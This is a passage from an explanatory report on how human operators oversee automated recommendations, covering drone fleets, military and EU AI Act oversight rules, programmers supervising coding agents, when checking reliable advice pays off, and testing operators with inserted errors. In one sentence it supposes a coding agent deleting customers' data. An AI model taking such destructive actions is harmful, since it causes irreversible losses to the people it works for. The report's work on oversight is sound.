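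This is the queue wait from the four-aircraft experiment on a much larger scale. Staffing based on average demand would not have prevented it, because a single event affected many cars at once. A company can shorten the queue by having the cars ask less often, but then a person checks fewer of their decisions. Federal vehicle safety standards do not settle this choice, because they cover the car's equipment and performance, not the number of cars per assistant or the time an assistant has to answer.

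### Military policy and the EU AI Act

US military policy does not require a person to approve every use of an autonomous weapon. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by choosing where and when to use a weapon, without reviewing each target it selects.

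The directive addresses verification indirectly. It requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, and tests under realistic conditions. It also exempts some supervised defensive weapons from an additional senior review, including weapons that protect bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The exemption allows for cases where time is short, but the directive sets no minimum time for checking a target and no limit on the operator's other tasks.

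Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is closer to the subject of the vehicle experiments. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

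Awareness of automation bias may not help much if, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded, training and instructions cannot prevent it. Article 14 does not require time for verification or limit concurrent tasks. Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could reasonably read "support" as including enough time, but the article does not say so.

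These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July delayed them until 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 14 will have little direct effect on unmanned vehicles such as drones, because the Act largely leaves AI in products covered by EU aviation law to that law and excludes systems for purely military use.

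### People who supervise AI agents

Programmers now face a version of the vehicle operator's problem. An AI agent can write and change software for several minutes without help, so a programmer can start several agents and attend to each in turn. The quantities that determine fan-out apply here too. Agents can finish at the same time, one can go wrong while the programmer is reading another's work, and the programmer has to remember what each agent was supposed to do when returning to it.

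Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in.

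That may be a sensible use of limited attention, but the figures do not show that experienced users caught a larger share of the agent's mistakes. An agent that does more without approval has more chances to do something worth interrupting. Experienced users may give it harder work, and people who found it unreliable may have stopped using it. The figures also do not separate people using one agent from people using several.

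Several differences make it risky to apply the vehicle results directly to programmers supervising coding agents. A paused agent usually loses only time, whereas a waiting drone uses up its battery. A programmer can often undo a change before it reaches customers, though not if the agent has already deleted customers' data. An agent's work also takes longer to check, because it may include hundreds of lines of code that runs but does the wrong thing, while the vehicle task has three numbers for each vehicle and a known right answer. Longer checks are more tempting to skip, so a second task could have larger effects than in the vehicle experiments. Nobody has measured this by giving programmers agents' work with known errors and varying how many agents they supervise.

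### When checking makes decisions worse

According to the gain formula, checking very reliable advice can cause more mistakes than it prevents. For someone who rejects 73% of wrong advice and 9% of right advice, as the students with the fuller display did in 2024, this happens once the software is right more than about 89% of the time. The table shows the result for 1,000 recommendations, not counting the time the operator spends checking.

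| Reliability | Mistakes if the operator accepts everything | Wrong advice accepted after checking | Right advice rejected after checking | How many times worse accepting wrong advice must be for checking to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 250 | 68 | 68 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 100 | 27 | 81 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 10 | 3 | 89 | 12 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.3 | 90 | 120 |

At 99% reliability, checking the software's advice raises the number of mistakes from 10 to about 92. Operators would probably come to trust such software and overrule it less often, so the real increase should be smaller. Still, where a mistake slightly delays a delivery, the organisation should let the software decide and give the operator more useful work.

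As the last column shows, a check that catches 73% of errors is worthwhile even at 99.9% reliability if accepting wrong advice is more than 120 times as bad as rejecting right advice. The difference is far greater than that if accepting wrong advice sends a drone into the path of a helicopter and rejecting right advice delays a parcel by two minutes. The organisation can also make rejection less harmful by having the drone hold its position while somebody looks again. The 90 unnecessary rejections then cause 90 short delays instead of 90 wrong decisions. Catching one error may also prevent many others, since every drone in a fleet may run the same faulty software.

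A failure's severity does not make it easier to catch. People probably won't keep catching 73% of errors when only one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong. The cockpit experiment with a single automation failure gives this some support. The possible harm is a good reason to want a check, but a busy person may not be able to provide it alone when errors are so rare.

Software can do part of this checking. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company MSBAI in which AI models propose actions and a separate set of rules checks each important action against fixed limits before it can take effect. Fatigue and competing tasks do not affect such a check. It could stop a drone from entering closed airspace, but it would not flag a boat as the slower of two permitted choices, because neither choice breaks a limit. The results come from the system's developers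 and mostly concern engineering software, so they do not show how much the rules would help a vehicle operator.

Grosvenor and colleagues argue that guidance for aviation, space and nuclear power is converging on independent checks of this kind and a person who keeps the authority to override the system. They cite an airspace management system that the FAA introduced in September 2026, which leaves air traffic controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart. A controller or drone pilot needs enough time and information, as well as the authority, to override a system.

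### Measures an organisation could take

Experiments support giving each operator fewer vehicles when each vehicle needs individual attention, as in the building search and *FleetScape*. But the Wing pilots, who could pause all their drones with one command, supervised far more vehicles with a light workload. An organisation should therefore limit the number of decisions per hour and set the number of vehicles accordingly. If each check takes 12 seconds, five vehicles that each produce 24 recommendations an hour need 24 minutes of checking per hour, while 50 vehicles that each produce one need 10 minutes.

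The evidence that supervising fewer vehicles would help operators catch wrong advice is indirect. The experiments that varied the number of vehicles measured objects collected, workload or situation awareness. None measured how the share of wrong recommendations that operators accepted changed with the number of vehicles.

The evidence more directly supports protecting time for verification. In the vehicle task, a shorter deadline and a second task each made participants use advice less accurately. An organisation could have a colleague take the radio during important decisions, or have the software hold back other requests. A similar rule already bars US airline crews from non-essential work during take-off, landing and most other flight below 10,000 feet. But no vehicle experiment has tested such a rule, and extra time helps only if people use it to check. In the 2025 experiments, students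 with no other work still chose the fuller display on fewer than half of the missions where they had a choice.

Quicker checks would help operators who are short of time. The fuller display made checks quicker in the vehicle task, but it mostly helped people accept correct advice. It would be better to make it easier to check the evidence that would expose a mistake. In one scenario that Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed students, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it. An explanation that it had "detected a person" would only repeat the error, but showing the video frame beside it would let the operator see the ball. Their guidelines recommend giving users a way to validate an explanation, leaving out operational details, and using icons instead of text. For the Australian task, a designer could highlight every factor on a route that is missing from the graph, provided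 the map's information does not come from the same faulty process as the advice.

A system's confidence can help decide which of its recommendations a person should check first. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang changed their display to show a full explanation only when a drone's confidence fell below a set level, and otherwise to show a coloured border indicating that the drone was acting on its own. This reduces reading, but if a drone mistakes a ball for a person with high confidence, the operator sees only the border. Grosvenor and colleagues similarly object that a model can be confident and wrong in conditions that are new to it.

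Breast screening provides the best evidence that triage can work for professionals who handle many cases. In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, software gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read the high-risk scans and one read the others, whereas normally two read every scan. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that the reading workload fell by 44% and the radiologists found 29% more cancers, without a significant increase in false alarms. The software also marked suspicious areas, so the sorting may not explain the extra detections. Because at least one radiologist still read every scan, the trial supports spending less effort on cases that look safe, but not leaving them unchecked.

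A vehicle operator who cannot check every confident recommendation could check a random sample. The sample will not catch most errors, but it can reveal a change in how often confident recommendations are wrong. Someone else could also do these checks later, when no vehicle is waiting.

To find out whether any of this works, an organisation has to test its own operators with their normal vehicles, radio traffic and deadlines, and include recommendations it knows to be wrong. Errors accumulate too slowly in ordinary records. If the software is right 99% of the time, a crew would encounter only 50 errors in about 5,000 recommendations, and might never learn which ones they were. Airport security has a similar problem because weapons are rare, so it inserts artificial images of them into screeners' X-ray pictures.

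Fifty inserted errors would give only a rough estimate of how often a crew catches them. If the crew caught 73%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 85%. Inserting all 50 in a single day would also make errors much more common than usual, which could make operators more alert and the estimate too high. Ten operators who each encountered one inserted error per shift would reach 50 in five shifts, under conditions much closer to their normal work. If an operator approved an inserted order, the software would have to cancel it before it reached a vehicle. The organisation should also measure how often operators reject good advice and how well they do their other tasks, because a crew could catch every inserted error by rejecting all advice or ignoring the radio.
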